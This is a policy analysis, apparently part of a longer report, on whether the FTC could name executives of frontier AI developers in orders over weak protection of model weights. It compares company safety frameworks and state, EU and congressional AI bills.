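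The FTC can demand testimony without accusing anyone. The investigation may end without a complaint, and even if the FTC filed one against Anthropic or OpenAI, it would not have to name an executive.

The list of documents resembles the evidence behind the Drizly complaint. Records of incidents and safeguards could support an unfairness count, and marketing and privacy policies could show whether a company had broken its promises. The list does not mention model weights, though "security incidents" could include an attempt to steal them.

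Testimony could still matter a great deal in holding executives personally responsible. The FTC never questioned Zuckerberg under oath, and its questions to Grandinetti left a gap in the case against him. FTC lawyers could get the kind of evidence missing from the complaint against Rellas by asking AI executives who decides on security and which warnings they have read.

Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. It had also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the administration's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Because the FTC has wide discretion over whom to name in an order, a personal order against an Anthropic executive would raise questions about political motive that the Drizly order did not. The administration's focus on the company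 does not show that the FTC's questions are improper.

Ferguson's public position suits an inquiry into harm that has already happened better than one into a theft of weights that has not yet injured any consumer. At a Reuters event in September, he said it was not the time for new laws and that the FTC should enforce the ones it has. He also rejected the idea that companies can blame their AI agents, which he compared to tools that someone has told to do a job.

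### Who decides on security at AI companies

Leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe who decides on security, which the FTC would need to know under the authority-to-control test. They revise these frameworks often, so the FTC would look at the version in force when the security lapse occurred.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the most direct answer. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, including security controls. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them.

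Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the company had put them in place. The board approved changes to the policy.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 relied on committees, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities. It did not give the final decision to a particular executive.

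From these documents, the FTC could easily show that OpenAI's chief executive had authority to control the security of weights. Delegating the decision would not change that, since the chief executive could take it back. At Anthropic, the FTC could name both officials, because the judge in the Amazon case held that an executive can have authority without sole control. Google would be harder, because the FTC would need minutes, emails or testimony to show who led the committees' decisions.

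The frameworks could also help the FTC prove knowledge, which was the weakest part of its case against Rellas. An executive has presumably read a report on the safeguards before approving them. If the report described a weakness that a thief later used, it would be evidence of the executive's knowledge, like the memos that Lindsay and Ghani received at Amazon.

The same report could also help the defense. Suppose the chief executive read in it that stronger protection would delay a model by six months and stop only a few more attackers, and she accepted the risk for reasons that several experts found sensible. A court that weighed the costs and benefits might decide that the company's security was not unfair, so there would be no violation for which to hold her liable. The FTC would have a stronger case against an executive who accepted a risk that a cheap measure could have removed.

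California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes some of this evidence compulsory. It requires large developers to publish frameworks describing their internal governance and how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. A company that wanted to shield its chief executive could describe a committee instead, but this would offer only limited protection if emails showed that the committee always deferred to one person.

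### The case for naming AI executives

The published frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic assigned the chief executive a part in decisions about safeguards. This supports the argument from concentrated control, against Wilson's objection that chief executives of large companies have little to do with the practices the FTC investigates. If the law puts no pressure on these executives, the strongest pressure left on them may be competition to release models.

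AI executives also change companies, often to found new ones. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. None of them left under an FTC order, and their moves don't indicate poor security. But they show that someone with the skill and reputation to lead a frontier developer can quickly raise money for another one, which an order binding only the first company would not cover.

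The proposed rules are also weakest for new labs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required only "large" developers to publish a plan for protecting weights, meaning those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A lab with no product could spend several billion dollars on training without having to publish a plan. California's law also has a revenue threshold, set at $500 million a year. A personal order based on computing power would apply to a founder's new lab before the lab had earned anything.

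Supporters can also point out that the FTC already has authority under Section 5, whereas Congress has passed none of the main frontier AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most measures in the strongest of them, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

The time saved could be small, however. The Drizly order came 30 months after the breach, even though both respondents settled without a trial. If someone stole a model's weights in December 2026 and the case took as long, the order would come in June 2029. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act a year after the theft, most of it would take effect at about the same time as the order, for every company it covered. An executive who fought the charges could delay a personal order by years.

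### The case against naming them

Frontier weights may attract foreign intelligence services, which can bribe or threaten employees, tamper with hardware and use software flaws that nobody else knows about. A company with good defenses could still lose its weights to such an attacker. Under a strict reading of "ensure", an executive would then be at fault for failing at something few companies could do without government help.

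A careful order can deal with most of the unfairness in this. Provision VII requires only a program, so a theft would not in itself be a violation. The order could make this clearer by naming the attackers that the program must stop. But the draft above requires only that the company detect and delay state attackers, so it would not prevent some of the thefts that governments fear most. Better protection could require vetted staff and secret intelligence about threats, and the FTC cannot supply either.

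Theft of model weights may also go undetected, which is a more serious problem for the FTC's usual method, because the agency cannot investigate a breach that nobody has discovered. Drizly's breach came to light because criminals were selling the customer records. An intelligence service that copied a model for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the original would still be in place.

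Personal liability could discourage executives from looking for a theft, because a company that keeps poor logs may never learn of anything it has to report. The draft order's yearly attempt to steal the weights is meant to prevent this, since it would reveal missing alarms even if no theft had occurred. But the test applies only after the FTC has found a violation and put someone under an order, so it makes no difference for the first theft at a company with no order.

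The company may also cover the executive's legal costs or penalties. The Drizly order does not forbid Rellas's employer to do so. The FRONTIER Act reserved its strictest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. For a company of that size, the maximum penalty for one violation that continued for a year would be less than 0.4 percent of that three-year revenue. The board might be willing to pay it to keep a valued chief executive.

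An order could forbid reimbursement, though a company could make up the difference with a larger bonus. Duties that the company cannot take over from the executive are more likely to influence behavior. The executive would have to sign sworn reports, explain the order to future employers and face questions from the FTC. These burdens would also deter some capable people from running frontier developers, and the draft order has no remedy for that.

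Finally, executives who fear a deception charge may promise less. A published framework is useful partly because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. If every promise could become evidence against the chief executive, lawyers would replace specific commitments with general ones.

This temptation exists even without personal orders. In May 2025, shortly before first applying a higher security standard to one of its models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company announced the change, so it deceived nobody, and it may have had good reasons. But the change shows how easily a developer can lower its own standard.

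The FRONTIER Act offers a modest remedy: a large developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of making a significant change to its framework. A fixed minimum would work better, because a company could not weaken it. In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations similarly called for the government to write binding safety standards, arguing that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" for public safety. If such standards existed, the FTC or another agency could hold an executive to them without punishing the developers that had promised the most.

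Better drafting could mostly resolve the objections about state attackers and reimbursement. Undetected theft would remain a problem because it undermines any system that takes effect only after a breach. This is a strong reason to prefer rules that apply to every frontier developer from the start, and to reserve personal orders for executives who have already failed once.

### Whether AI laws name a responsible person

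Lawmakers largely agree that developers should protect their model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that nearly all the American and international frameworks it examined require such security measures. Lawmakers are much less willing to make a named person answerable for those measures.

| Law or bill | What it requires on security | Is a named person answerable? |
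|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights | No; penalties fall on the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's law | No; penalties fall on the developer |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign set a security goal and measures to meet it | Partly; they assign risk duties to senior managers, but the EU fines the company |
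| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | The sponsors' announcement mentions no such person |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The government must approve an advanced model before release | Hashim and colleagues describe no such duty |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Large developers publish a plan for protecting weights and undergo a yearly audit | No such duty in the summary; willfully defying an emergency order is a crime |

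SB 53 requires a company to describe its governance but not to name a responsible officer. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This ban resembles the FTC's deception rule but is better suited to weights, because the state would not have to show that consumers relied on the statement. The law's reporting duty is weaker, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and in many cases nobody would know for months whether it had.

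The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it set no penalty for those staff. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, which doesn't require developers to designate anyone. The act gives oversight to the Department of Financial Services, which already requires the heads of banks to sign yearly statements about cybersecurity. New York could use that requirement as a model for AI developers.

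The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest in assigning responsibility. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must make particular members of its management responsible for managing the risks from its models. At least one executive must support and monitor that work without running the business activities that create the risks. This separation is valuable because a head of research who wants to release a model is badly placed to judge whether its weights are safe.

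But the managers answer to their own company. If the company breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code has no equivalent of the temporary bans on managers under the EU's cybersecurity directive, and its duties do not carry over when someone changes jobs.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act has the most demanding rules for companies. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that it would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Government evaluators might well find weak security before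 a thief did, but neither account suggests that a chief executive would be personally responsible for fixing it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect require developers to get a license for each advanced model. A licensing system could easily include personal duties, since the government could refuse approval until a named executive had accepted responsibility in writing for the security of the weights.

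The FRONTIER Act would treat any unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt, which is stricter than California's rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes civil penalties for developers of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill's only criminal offense is willfully violating an emergency government order to restrict a model. An executive might be prosecuted for defying such an order, but that offense, like the concealment for which Sullivan was convicted, does not depend on how well the company protected its systems. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

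At least one developer, Anthropic, has proposed that the law require each covered company's safety framework to identify "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for carrying it out. Regulators would then know whom to question after a theft, and the company could no longer claim that nobody was in charge. But the requirement could also protect the chief executive, who could blame that officer, as security chiefs feared after Sullivan's conviction. New York's banking rule avoids this by requiring both the top executive and the security chief to sign.

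Even groups that want much stricter regulation have focused on companies. In their letter, ARI and its allies asked for binding standards, independent audits and freedom for states to pass their own laws, but not for personal duties for executives. None of the three federal bills before Congress would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could require a chief executive's signature without waiting for Congress.
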